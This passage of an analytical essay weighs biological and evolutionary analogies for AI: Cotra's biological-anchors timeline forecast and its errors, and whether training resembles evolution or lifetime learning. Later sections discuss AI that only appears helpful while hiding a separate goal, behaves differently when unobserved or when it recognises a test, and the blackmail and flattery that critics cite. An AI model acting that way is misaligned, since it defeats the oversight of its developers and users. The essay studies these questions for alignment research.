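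Both views count against a universal ratio. An engineer who wants only range can compete quite easily with a bird that must also land on a nest. The same engineer may do much worse against a hummingbird at hovering, because selection has closely shaped its wing for that task. The size of the gap therefore depends on what selection favoured as well as on how good the engineers are.

### Whether alignment could have such a ratio

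For alignment, the cost half of the ratio is easy to estimate. A 20-watt brain that runs for 20 years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $175 at Christiano's price. The other half would be the amount of alignment this energy produces, which has no agreed unit.

One could compare people and AI models by counting failures in a narrow behaviour, but the result would depend on what the count is divided by, as it does in flight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person betrays a confidence once in 1,000 conversations and has 10,000 conversations a year, while an AI model does so once in 100,000 conversations and has a billion a year. The AI's failure rate per conversation is a hundredth of the person's, but it betrays 10,000 confidences a year and the person betrays ten. Someone choosing a confidant would care about the rate per conversation, while a government might care more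 about the yearly total.

It is also unclear which evolved minds to use for the comparison. Selection did not shape people to carry out someone else's intentions, so even very considerate people may be far from the best a mind could be at this. That is mildly encouraging for engineers, who can aim at that one quality directly, although it doesn't show how to achieve it.

Even a reliable ratio would mean something different for alignment. A hospital can make up for an inefficient dialysis machine by using more electricity. If an AI were 27 times as likely as a trusted colleague to deceive its users, more electricity would help only if it went into better training or into checks that caught the deception. The figures for chips and kidneys therefore give almost no reason to revise an estimate of how hard alignment is.

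## Timing: forecasts of AI based on the brain and on evolution

Comparisons between chips and brains provide little evidence about alignment, but forecasters have used them to estimate when AI will match human abilities. The most detailed attempt is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI has not yet done this, so nobody can check her final forecast, but six years of data are enough to check several of the numbers behind it.

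### From brains to dates

A biological anchor is a biological quantity, such as the amount of computation a brain does, that forecasters use to estimate what AI will require. Cotra used several to estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, and then estimated when someone could afford to run that many.

The approach she trusted most starts from the brain, which she credited with about $10^{15}$ operations a second. She assumed that an AI would need ten times as many, partly because of Christiano's survey of machines and organs. A network of that size, built like the networks of 2020, would have about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters. Larger networks need more training examples, so the total is

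$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here $F$ is the number of operations per second of experience and $P$ is the number of parameters. The last term, $KP^{\alpha}$, is the number of examples a network of that size needs, with $\alpha$ roughly 0.8. $H$ is the horizon length, the number of seconds of experience needed to get one signal of how well the network did.

Cotra was most uncertain about $H$, the horizon. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, whereas someone who starts a company may wait years for it. She therefore split this approach into three hypotheses, with typical horizons of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about a year.

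She added three more hypotheses:

- **Lifetime.** A brain running for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does $10^{24}$ operations. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000. AI systems already needed far more data than a person does, evolution gives babies a head start, and Christiano's survey had put machines furthest behind organs on manufacturing cost. She then ruled out amounts so small that some company would already have succeeded, which raised the median to $10^{28}$.
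- **Genome.** This keeps the brain's speed but gives the network only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, and assumes horizons of a year or more.
- **Evolution.** Most animals in history were tiny, so Cotra took a nematode worm as the average ancestor. About $10^{21}$ worms, each doing $10^4$ operations a second for $10^{16}$ seconds, come to $10^{41}$ operations.

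| Hypothesis | Median operations needed | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The remaining 10% was for the possibility that even evolution's total would be too little.

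In 2020 a dollar bought about $10^{17}$ operations, so the computation in the medium-horizon estimate would have cost about $300 quadrillion. Cotra expected three trends to make it affordable. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest project would rise from about $1 million to $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of American GDP.

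*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, an essay on the report, adds up thirty years of growth in the computation available for training. Cheaper computation and better algorithms each contribute a factor of about $10^{3.5}$, and higher spending contributes $10^6$, for a total of $10^{13}$. The largest training runs of 2020 used around $10^{23}$ operations, so a project in 2050 would have the equivalent of $10^{36}$. Forecasters call this effective computation, because it counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. That amount would be enough for the medium-horizon hypothesis but not for the long-horizon or evolution hypotheses.

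*Biological anchors* reports that weighting all the hypotheses gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that the estimates were "very much in flux". She had moved her own median to 2040 by August 2022, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

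Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that no such calculation could produce a date. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would forecast that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. We can see that this would be silly because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. They also use computation differently, he argued, and a forecast based on computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about that difference.

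On his account, the date depends on how much hardware there is, how much people know about building AI, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Only the amount of hardware has been graphed reliably. In 1988, Moravec forecast human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match his estimate of the brain's computing speed, 10 trillion operations a second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but nobody had built human-level AI by 2010.

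Yudkowsky also doubted that the effect of new ideas could be modeled as a steady reduction in the computation a task needs. If better algorithms halved that amount every two or three years, the techniques of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, with only 8 to 16 times as much computing power. He didn't believe they could have done so.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky was attacking a claim the report didn't make. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he had already interpreted the calculation as a soft upper bound on the date of transformative AI, because once a brute-force route becomes affordable, somebody will probably take it or find a cheaper one. The bound can hold even if the eventual AI is nothing like a brain. Cotra made the same argument, but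 she treated her median as a central estimate because other obstacles, such as a lack of suitable data, might cause delays.

Karnofsky's reply works only if the brute-force route would succeed, which Yudkowsky thought unlikely. He suspected that the GPT design of 2020, scaled to the size of a brain, would stall at about the level of GPT-4. Progress since then has not stalled, and no wholly new method has replaced neural networks. But developers have added a lot of reinforcement learning and now let models compute for longer before answering, so nobody has tested his prediction about the unmodified design.

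The evolution figure is an especially uncertain bound. *Examining Evolution* objects that natural selection acted on whole organisms and their surroundings, so a true simulation would have to include every atom. It puts the total at $10^{70}$ operations, although the numbers it multiplies come to $10^{60}$. Either total would make the bound useless. But Cotra had a good reason to think that engineers need far less computation than evolution used. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft very well, took about $10^{23}$ operations to train. She estimated that evolution used that many in under a second at a time when the most intelligent animals resembled tiny jellyfish.

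### What the forecast got wrong

Scott Alexander revisited the report in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (which misstates the evolution anchor as $10^{45}$). Cotra's inputs implied that effective computation would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that it actually grew 10.7-fold a year.

Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close. Her main error was in algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of the 1.3-fold she forecast. Measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the shortfall. She also made a minor error by not allowing for longer training runs.

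Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't practise on a task that no system has yet done. Later work suggested the opposite, finding much faster gains on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's. Cotra had said that she'd spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

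In 2023, Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model that also lets AI speed up AI research, which brought the date forward by about ten years. When John Crox, another forecaster, put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of about 2030. The corrected inputs therefore don't explain the whole change from 2052.

Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher still. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty. It then uses data on training computation to separate the effects of more hardware and better software. According to Epoch AI's summary of the work, the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year.

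At the top of the range, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold algorithmic progress a year for developers catching up to a level others have already reached. This may overstate the progress, because training compute doesn't include the additional computation recent models do while answering, a point raised in the discussion of the essay on LessWrong.

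These rates may not last. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as partly a product of investment in computation, so a slowdown in that investment would also slow algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements help more at larger scales. One example is the transformer, whose advantage over the older networks it replaced grows with scale, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Yudkowsky was therefore at least partly right that no single yearly discount describes new ideas well.

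### How much the biology contributed

A simplified calculation separates the anchors from the trend lines. Start with $10^{23}$ operations in 2020, let effective computation grow at a constant rate, and see when it reaches each anchor:

| Hypothesis | Reached at 3.6-fold a year | Reached at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
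| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's own dates were later because she expected growth to slow. In her model, the evolution hypothesis doesn't reach even odds until about 2090.

The anchors differ by thirteen orders of magnitude, but at the faster growth rate the dates they imply all fall within about twelve years of one another. A thousandfold error in an anchor moves the date by only three years, while correcting the growth rate moves the medium-horizon date by almost ten. So as long as growth stays this fast, the choice of biological anchor matters much less than the growth rate. If growth slowed sharply around 2030, the choice would matter a great deal, because the long-horizon and evolution figures could then take decades to reach.

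Biology supplied a target, which the trend lines couldn't. Predicting a date from a graph of rising computation requires an estimate of how much is enough, just as the graph of engine power required a figure for bird muscle. Cotra's target seems to have been reasonable, but the evidence is still thin. At 10.7-fold growth, the largest training runs at the end of 2026 are worth about $10^{30}$ operations in 2020 terms. They have passed the lifetime anchor without transforming the world, which counts slightly against a hypothesis that Cotra already thought unlikely. If algorithms improved sixfold a year instead, the figure is about $10^{32}$, and the runs have passed the short-horizon anchor as well.

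Alexander believes the short horizon has failed for another reason, since models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. But he seems to confuse how long a task takes a person with Cotra's horizon, which is the delay before a model gets feedback in training. If anything, the short-horizon hypothesis would predict that a model trained mostly on next-word prediction could do hours of human work.

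The weighted average of the six hypotheses' exponents is 34.5, almost exactly the medium-horizon figure, and Alexander notes that removing the other five hypotheses barely changes the central estimate. He can't tell whether this shows good method or good luck. David Roodman reviewed a draft in 2020, and his main criticism was of the report's "ecumenical" approach (*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*).

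Averaging the six hypotheses made the forecast look more reliable than it was, because all six relied on the same growth rates, and an error in those rates moved every date in the same direction. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised the model for treating such rates as fixed numbers instead of ranges. Cotra stated very wide uncertainty about biological inputs such as worms and genomes, but the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now expect.

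### Why there is no such forecast for alignment

Cotra's method needs a measurable input, a steady trend in it, and some reason to think that enough of it will produce the result. Capability has all of these, at least roughly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, responded with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and said that perplexity can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. Perplexity is an incomplete measure even of capability. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that, at fixed perplexity, freely downloadable models still improve about half as fast as the best models of that kind.

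Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a particular milestone. The limits would rest partly on a number that both companies can plot over several years, but nobody has a similar curve for the milestones. Perplexity can't provide one because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

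Alignment effort can be measured in researchers or money, but nobody knows how much of either would be enough. Human upbringing doesn't provide a useful estimate either. Some time ago, AI developers passed Cotra's estimate of the computation a brain performs in its first 32 years, but nobody thinks their models became caring at that point. Kindness in people depends on what a brain learns and which rewards guide it, and extra computation supplies neither. A company that spends ten times as much on training can expect lower perplexity, but it has no comparable reason to expect a model with the right goals.

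## Which natural process AI training resembles: evolution or learning in one lifetime

Pessimists who cite contraception are comparing AI training with evolution, while optimists who cite kind adults are comparing it with learning in one lifetime. Each side's argument requires a high relevance $r$ for its own comparison. The right value of $r$ for each comparison depends largely on which natural process corresponds to gradient descent.

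### Two ways to match the parts

A network's architecture is its layout, including how many layers it has and how they connect. A reward function is the rule that scores the network's behaviour in training.

| In nature | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Developers' search for good designs |
| Genome | The model's parameters | Architecture and reward function |
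| What one person learns | What the model works out while in use | Gradient descent |
| Connections between neurons | No clear counterpart | The model's parameters |
| An adult human | The trained model | The trained model |
| The modern world | Situations the model meets after training | A new set of training data |

Whether AI training resembles evolution or learning in one lifetime changes what we can infer from people's taste for ice cream. If training is like evolution, a modern person eating ice cream resembles a model that developers trained on one kind of data and then deployed on another. Pope rejects this comparison because nobody alive today grew up in the ancestral environment. A forager's child learned to love honey and a modern child learns to love ice cream, with much the same reward circuitry but different experience. Pope calls these separate training runs. On that view,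 the modern sweet tooth is not goal misgeneralisation, since no trained system moved from one environment to the other.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, doesn't find this comforting, because if people's wants depend so heavily on the details of their experience, developers who train each new model on new data with new methods should expect surprises too. The sweet tooth also still illustrates a failure under Pope's mapping, but a different kind, which a developer would call goal misspecification. Evolution built in a reward for sweetness when sweet things were mostly fruit and honey, and the reward stayed the same when ice cream arrived.

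Researchers also disagree about how much a lifetime of learning contributes to what people want. Answering a question in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes said that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, including the brain's architecture and its rewards. He contrasts this view with that of the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who think learning matters less, and he places Yudkowsky and Soares nearer to them. If genes specify people's desires fairly directly, evolution is the better match for training, so the choice between the two comparisons depends partly on how much genes can specify.

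### The genome bottleneck

The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each is one of four chemical letters, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with the size of models such as Llama 3.1 405B. At 16 bits each, that model's 405 billion parameters fill 810 gigabytes, about 1,080 times as much as the genome.

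These are storage sizes, which overstate the useful information in both. Engineers can compress such a model to four bits per parameter without ruining it, which lowers the ratio to 270. The gap between genome and brain is even larger. An adult brain has about 100 trillion connections, so the genome has less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each one, even if it did nothing but describe the brain. Because of this limit, called the genome bottleneck, genes can't list the strengths of the connections. They can only provide rules for growing a brain and for changing it through experience.

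The bottleneck is a good reason not to match the genome with a model's parameters, but the genome doesn't closely match an architecture and reward function either. A programmer can write a language model's architecture in a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of a megabyte. The genome's 750 megabytes probably leave room for many instincts, even excluding the genes for livers and bones.

Selection is also slow. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that it added a few bits of information per generation to our ancestors' genes, and they think gradient descent learns far more from a thousand batches of text than genes gain from a thousand generations of selection. The exact limit on selection is hard to determine because sexual reproduction lets it act on many genes at once.

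The bigger difference is what each process can change. Suppose a boy learns at ten that he can get out of trouble by blaming his sister. Natural selection can't weaken the connections in his brain that produce the habit. At most, if people who blame their siblings have fewer descendants, genes that make the habit slightly less likely will spread over many generations. Now suppose that during training a chatbot blames a colleague for its own mistake, and the developers' scoring penalises this. Gradient descent can adjust all the chatbot's parameters at once, each according to how much it contributed to that answer.

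Natural selection does have one advantage over gradient descent, in that a mutation can change how a brain grows, while gradient descent only adjusts the weights of an architecture that engineers have fixed.

### When mutation and gradient descent coincide

Despite these differences, the two processes can follow the same mathematics. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a program that trains a neural network by random mutation. At each step, the program adds a small random number to each parameter. It keeps the change if the error $U$ falls, or with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta U}$ if the error rises by $\Delta U$. A larger $\beta$ means stricter selection.

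To see why this leads to gradient descent, take a tiny mutation $\epsilon$ and its exact opposite, $-\epsilon$, which are equally likely. One raises the error and the other lowers it by almost the same amount. The program always keeps the downhill one and sometimes rejects the uphill one, so on average it drifts downhill. Averaged over every possible direction, the sideways movements cancel, which leaves

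$$\frac{d\langle x_i\rangle}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $\langle x_i\rangle$ is the average value of one parameter over many runs and $\sigma$ is the typical size of a mutation. This is the gradient descent rule from the start of the report, with $\beta\sigma^2/2$ as the step size. Any single run also wanders at random. Whitelam and colleagues tested a version that rejects every mutation that raises the error. They used it to train a 90-parameter network to reproduce a sine curve, and compared the average of 1,000 runs with the matching form of gradient descent. The two visibly corresponded, even though the mutations were not infinitely small.

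The result makes sense because when a search mutates equally in all directions and responds only to tiny differences in a smooth function, only the gradient can give it a direction.

One can extend the proof to a simple model of natural selection, but only under conditions that real populations don't meet:

- What counts as fit never changes, even as rivals, prey and parasites evolve.
- The genome is a fixed list of continuous quantities, not a string of letters that can lengthen or shorten.
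- Mutations are vanishingly small and equally likely in every direction.
- Each generation is one parent with two offspring, one of which survives, and genes never mix. (A large population that mixes genes also works, provided that it never splits into separate species.)

Even if all of these held, the bottleneck would remain. Whitelam and colleagues' program mutates the network's own parameters, whereas natural selection mutates a genome, and development and experience then form the brain's connections. The equivalence shows that selection moves through possible genomes roughly as gradient descent moves through possible networks, but not that a genome is like a network.

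Random mutation also becomes very inefficient in large networks. With $N$ parameters, only about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of a typical mutation's length lies along the gradient, or about one part in 640,000 for a network with 405 billion parameters.

### Whether culture explains humanity's sudden rise

Soares's "sharp left turn" argument draws a second lesson from evolution, besides the one about contraception. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons very quickly by evolutionary standards, with much the same brain, and Soares expects AI abilities to leap in a similar way.

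Pope replies that the human leap came from culture. In most species, he argues, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only the slight change in the population's genes carries over. Humans began to pass on part of what they learned through culture. He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. By this estimate, even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives them, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

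So brains could have improved smoothly throughout, and progress would still have sped up sharply once learning started to accumulate. Pope argues that developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they put most of their computation into training one large model instead of running billions of steps and deleting the result. They do train each new model from scratch, but each uses so much more computation than the last that reusing the old work wouldn't help much.

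He says a developer would have to do three strange things to repeat evolution's leap for the same reasons: build a learner whose objective doesn't include human values, devote billions of times as much optimisation to it as to the process that built it, and let it run without supervision. Researchers have tried training one learning process inside another. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner process as on the outer one, and a later study got about the same performance after removing nearly all the inner computation.

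Mowshowitz considers these conditions arbitrary. He argues that an inner learner only has to be better at the things that matter, by any factor, and that supervision helps only if it works. Reproductive success has always supervised human culture in a sense, since groups that embraced celibacy stayed small, but culture now changes too fast for that supervision to work. He also thinks Pope concedes too much. Pope accepts that AI could still advance very quickly if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data. Mowshowitz thinks both look very much like people working out how to teach other people, which Pope says caused the human leap.

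Mowshowitz argues that we would surely be less worried about AI if civilisation had progressed gradually over millions of years and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness, so what actually happened must be evidence for worry. Pope thinks culture made civilisation's sudden leap predictable anyway, so the leap doesn't need to be explained by a general tendency towards sudden leaps.

Mowshowitz and Pope can both be right about the direction of the update and still disagree about its size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sudden human rise had a 99% chance if learning systems generally tend to leap and a 95% chance if they don't, because culture would have caused one anyway. Seeing the rise then moves a 50% belief in the general tendency only to 51%, whereas seeing no rise, as in the world Mowshowitz imagines, would have cut it to 17%. Anyone who doubts Pope's account of the history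 should lower the 95%. If it were 50%, seeing the rise would move the belief to 66%.

Pope's explanation is plausible, but 95% seems too confident. Animals also pass on some of what they learn through teaching and imitation, and beavers leave their young a dammed river. About a tenth of the neurons in two regions of a monkey's cortex fire both when it acts and when it watches another do the same thing, which looks like a mechanism for imitation. If our ancestors could already pass on learning, it is odd that they took so long to gain such an enormous benefit from it. Perhaps the change came when ideas began to spread faster than people forgot them. That would have started a second evolutionary search, among ideas rather than genes, which soon produced fire, symbols and trade. If the leap depended on chancing on the right starting combination, a similar one would be harder to rule out for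 AI. In Pope's favor, speech conveys far more than imitation does, including the reasons for doing something, and beaver dams don't get better with each generation.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes objects that people do more than pass ideas on. They also judge which ideas hold up and build on those, without a fixed limit. He imagines mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who come out knowing more mathematics. In 2023 he thought language models lacked a comparable ability, and he expected fast progress once somebody added it. AI systems have since proved long-standing conjectures, often with software that checks every step. Byrnes's remaining question is how well they can improve in subjects such as law or military strategy, where no such checker exists.

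### Long reasoning and the return of evolution

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, usually with a reward based on whether the final answer is right. Some critics of Pope think this makes the comparison to evolution apt again. A long attempt at a hard problem is a bit like a lifetime. The model tries things, learns what fails and changes its plan, but it receives a single reward at the end, much as natural selection depends on how many offspring an organism leaves.

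Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning only partly resembles evolution. Gradient descent can reward or penalise particular steps in the reasoning, whereas natural selection cannot act directly on what an animal saw or thought. A model also starts each problem with what it has already learned, including a good deal about human values, while a baby starts with little more than its genes provide. The model also goes through fewer steps per reward, perhaps 100,000 words, compared with Pope's figure of 1.2 billion updates per human generation.

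Developers could remove some of these safeguards. If they reward only results, or let models reason in a form that people can't read, they can no longer correct the intermediate steps. *A lens on the sharp left turn* draws a similar point from Byrnes's story about an intelligent designer called Ev, who sets up the first humans and then leaves them alone for 100,000 years. In the story, how long a learner runs without correction matters, regardless of which biological process it resembles.

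AI development also has some of the waste that Pope says it lacks. What a model works out in one conversation is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves it or trains on it, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. Developers have begun to let AI agents keep notes and share them. Nobody knows how much this could add, and Pope's estimate for humans is no reason to expect a factor of 100,000.

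### What fine control implies

Both camps accept that gradient descent controls a network far more finely than selection controls a brain. They draw opposite conclusions from it.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that fine control makes motives predictable. They compare evolution to writing a program that trains a network, which is much less direct than training the network yourself. They expect the indirect method to give odd results, and argue that those results reveal little about the direct one. They think gradient descent is closer to human learning, since both act on the connections that produce behaviour. For example, a person who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will almost certainly come to agree. Pope adds that this kind of control works even when the people in charge have no idea how the system functions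 inside.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion from the bottleneck, arguing that the genome's small size helped evolution produce people who really cared about their friends. Looking like a good friend helped our ancestors survive, but a complete guide to faking it would not have fit in the genome. Genes for really caring were a more compact way to produce the same appearance. People also had to seem honest long before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe. A model trained by gradient descent has room for an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can learn what a friend would say in each situation without becoming a friend. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that one can learn to predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

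Barnett and colleagues show that training data predicts behaviour in situations like those in the data, but two different motives can produce the same behaviour in those situations. In their own example, medieval merchants grew up hearing that interest was a sin, and many of them charged it anyway, disguised as a fee for exchanging currency. Someone who knew what the merchants had been taught could have predicted what they would say about lending, but not what they would do when money was at stake.

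Yudkowsky and Soares show that gradient descent could produce a model that only appears to want to help, but not that it will. They acknowledge that gradient descent still has some bias towards simple solutions. A model that hides a separate goal needs that goal, the ability to pretend, and a way to tell when to stop pretending, which may be more complicated than wanting to help. A small genome also can't be their whole explanation, because lions have one too, and male lions routinely kill other males' cubs. The social life of early humans must explain much of the difference, and nobody knows which parts of it mattered.

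This argument also weakens the pessimists' own case. The more gradient descent differs from selection, the less evolution's results carry over to AI, whether they are fortunate, like friendship, or unfortunate, like indifference to genetic fitness. Pessimists can still say that evolution shows training *can* miss its target. The optimists' comparison with human learning is also limited, because a child gets hungry, wants company and has to live with the people it deceives, while a language model starts by predicting text. Pope himself says that human learning isn't very informative about AI, only more informative than evolution, which he regards as a very low bar. The lifetime comparison has a stronger case as a guide to how training changes a mind, but that alone doesn't give it a high $r$ on the question of kindness.

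### Observations that would favour each side

Barnett and colleagues complain that the pessimists' theory fits any behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares regard a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that, by the same logic, a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office. But nobody has adjusted the coworker's brain millions of times to make the offer more appealing. A waiter who smiles for tips is a closer comparison. The smile is poor evidence that the waiter likes the customer, even though few such waiters are plotting anything.

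The two views do make different predictions in some situations:

| Observation | If fine control gives predictable motives | If training taught only the appearance |
|---|---|---|
| The model is friendly in ordinary use | Expected | Expected |
| It behaves just as well when it believes nobody is checking and it could gain by cheating | Expected | Surprising |
| Training against one kind of deception reduces very different kinds | Expected | Surprising |
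| Developers can forecast its choices in unfamiliar situations from its training data | Expected | Surprising |

Friendliness in ordinary use has a likelihood ratio close to 1, even over millions of conversations. The other rows are more informative but harder to test, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. Failures in those rows also need interpretation. Barnett and colleagues argue that the misconduct that pessimists cite, such as blackmail and flattery, is recognisably human and so suggests that models learn human drives from human text. That would count against the idea that training produces alien goals, but it would be less reassuring about alignment, because a model that had learned blackmail from human text would still not be doing what its makers intended.

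## Humans and genetic fitness: the argument that alignment is hard

The pessimists' argument from contraception has several steps, and most critics reject only one or two of them.

### The argument step by step

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. Training can produce a network that does search, which they call a mesa-optimiser, after a Greek word for "below". Such a network has its objective because that objective led to good scores in training, not because anyone wrote it in.

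To illustrate goal misgeneralisation, Hubinger and colleagues describe a program rewarded for reaching the door in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, it may competently head for the red objects instead. They describe human evolution in the same terms, but warn in a footnote that the comparison doesn't hold up under close scrutiny, calling it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)".

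Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this argument more heavily. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue between Jacob Cannell and a critic who writes as TekhneMakre, quotes Soares's essay on the sharp left turn. Soares points out that apes can't reason about genes, so they eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good. Humans can reason about genes, but they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and mate for the sake of their genes.

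In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also claims that people's desires still served their genetic fitness when farming began, which he places about 40,000 years into the 50,000-year rise of modern humans. He says the two diverged later, when technology advanced in one quick burst. If he is right, anyone who had tested humans before that burst would have found little wrong.

The examples in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* show different degrees of failure. Ice cream at least supplies energy, while sucralose doesn't. Contraception is the strongest example, because people who use it know that it prevents pregnancy, so ignorance can't explain their choice.

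The whole argument goes roughly like this:

1. Over a very long time, natural selection favoured one thing, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. It produced intelligent creatures that want other things.
3. Getting those other things used to go along with fitness, but this changed when people gained new options.
4. AI training resembles selection in the way that matters, because it keeps whatever scores well and does not write in a goal.
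5. The human result is typical of such processes.
6. An AI with new options will pursue its own goals skilfully enough to do great harm.

Steps 1 and 2 are enough for the weak conclusion that selecting for X *can* yield a mind that doesn't want X, since one case shows that this is possible. The strong conclusion, that selecting for X *almost always* yields such a mind, also requires the human result to be typical. Applying either conclusion to AI requires step 4, which Pope rejects because he thinks evolution is the wrong thing to compare to training. Steps 3 and 6 explain why a mismatch could stay hidden and then become dangerous.

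Yudkowsky has reasons that don't depend on biology for thinking the human result is typical. He argues that if a mind has false beliefs, its predictions fail and training corrects the beliefs, but if its goal works well in every training case and badly elsewhere, training doesn't correct it. He also thinks that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which a search will tend to find, and that wanting what the trainer wants has no such core. He therefore expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its goals do.

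These reasons would be just as good or bad if humans had never evolved. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* similarly argues that a network's low error doesn't show how the network achieves it, so its behaviour in new conditions is hard to predict without further study. Evolution is then one piece of evidence for a general argument. Without that argument, the claim that the human result is typical would rest on a single case.

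### Whether selection had fitness as its target

Kaj Sotala, another AI safety researcher, attacks the first step in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). He imagines breeding pale moths. Each of 100 moths carries two copies of a colour gene, which has a pale version and a dark version. Thirty-six moths have two pale copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. Sotala lets a moth breed if it looks pale enough to him, which all 36 of the pale moths do, along with 36 of the mixed ones and 8 of the dark ones. If every breeding moth passes on 100 copies, the fitness of each version is the number of copies passed on, divided by the number at the start:

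$$w_{\text{pale}} = \frac{3600 + 1800}{120} = 45 \qquad w_{\text{dark}} = \frac{1800 + 800}{80} = 32.5$$

The pale version's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. Sotala says it would be odd to call this breeding for fitness, because he was breeding for paleness and the two fitness values only measure how strongly he favoured it. The philosophical paper *concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) likewise holds that fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection under each of four major definitions, including inclusive fitness.

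The traits that selection favours also keep changing. Pale moths were common in England until soot blackened the cities. Dark moths then became common, and pale ones came back when the air cleared. Some bacteria make a toxin that kills their rivals, plus an antidote to it. When only immune bacteria are left, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection favours those that stop. Making the antidote soon wastes energy too, so it also disappears. Once no bacteria have the antidote, a strain that makes both can take over again.

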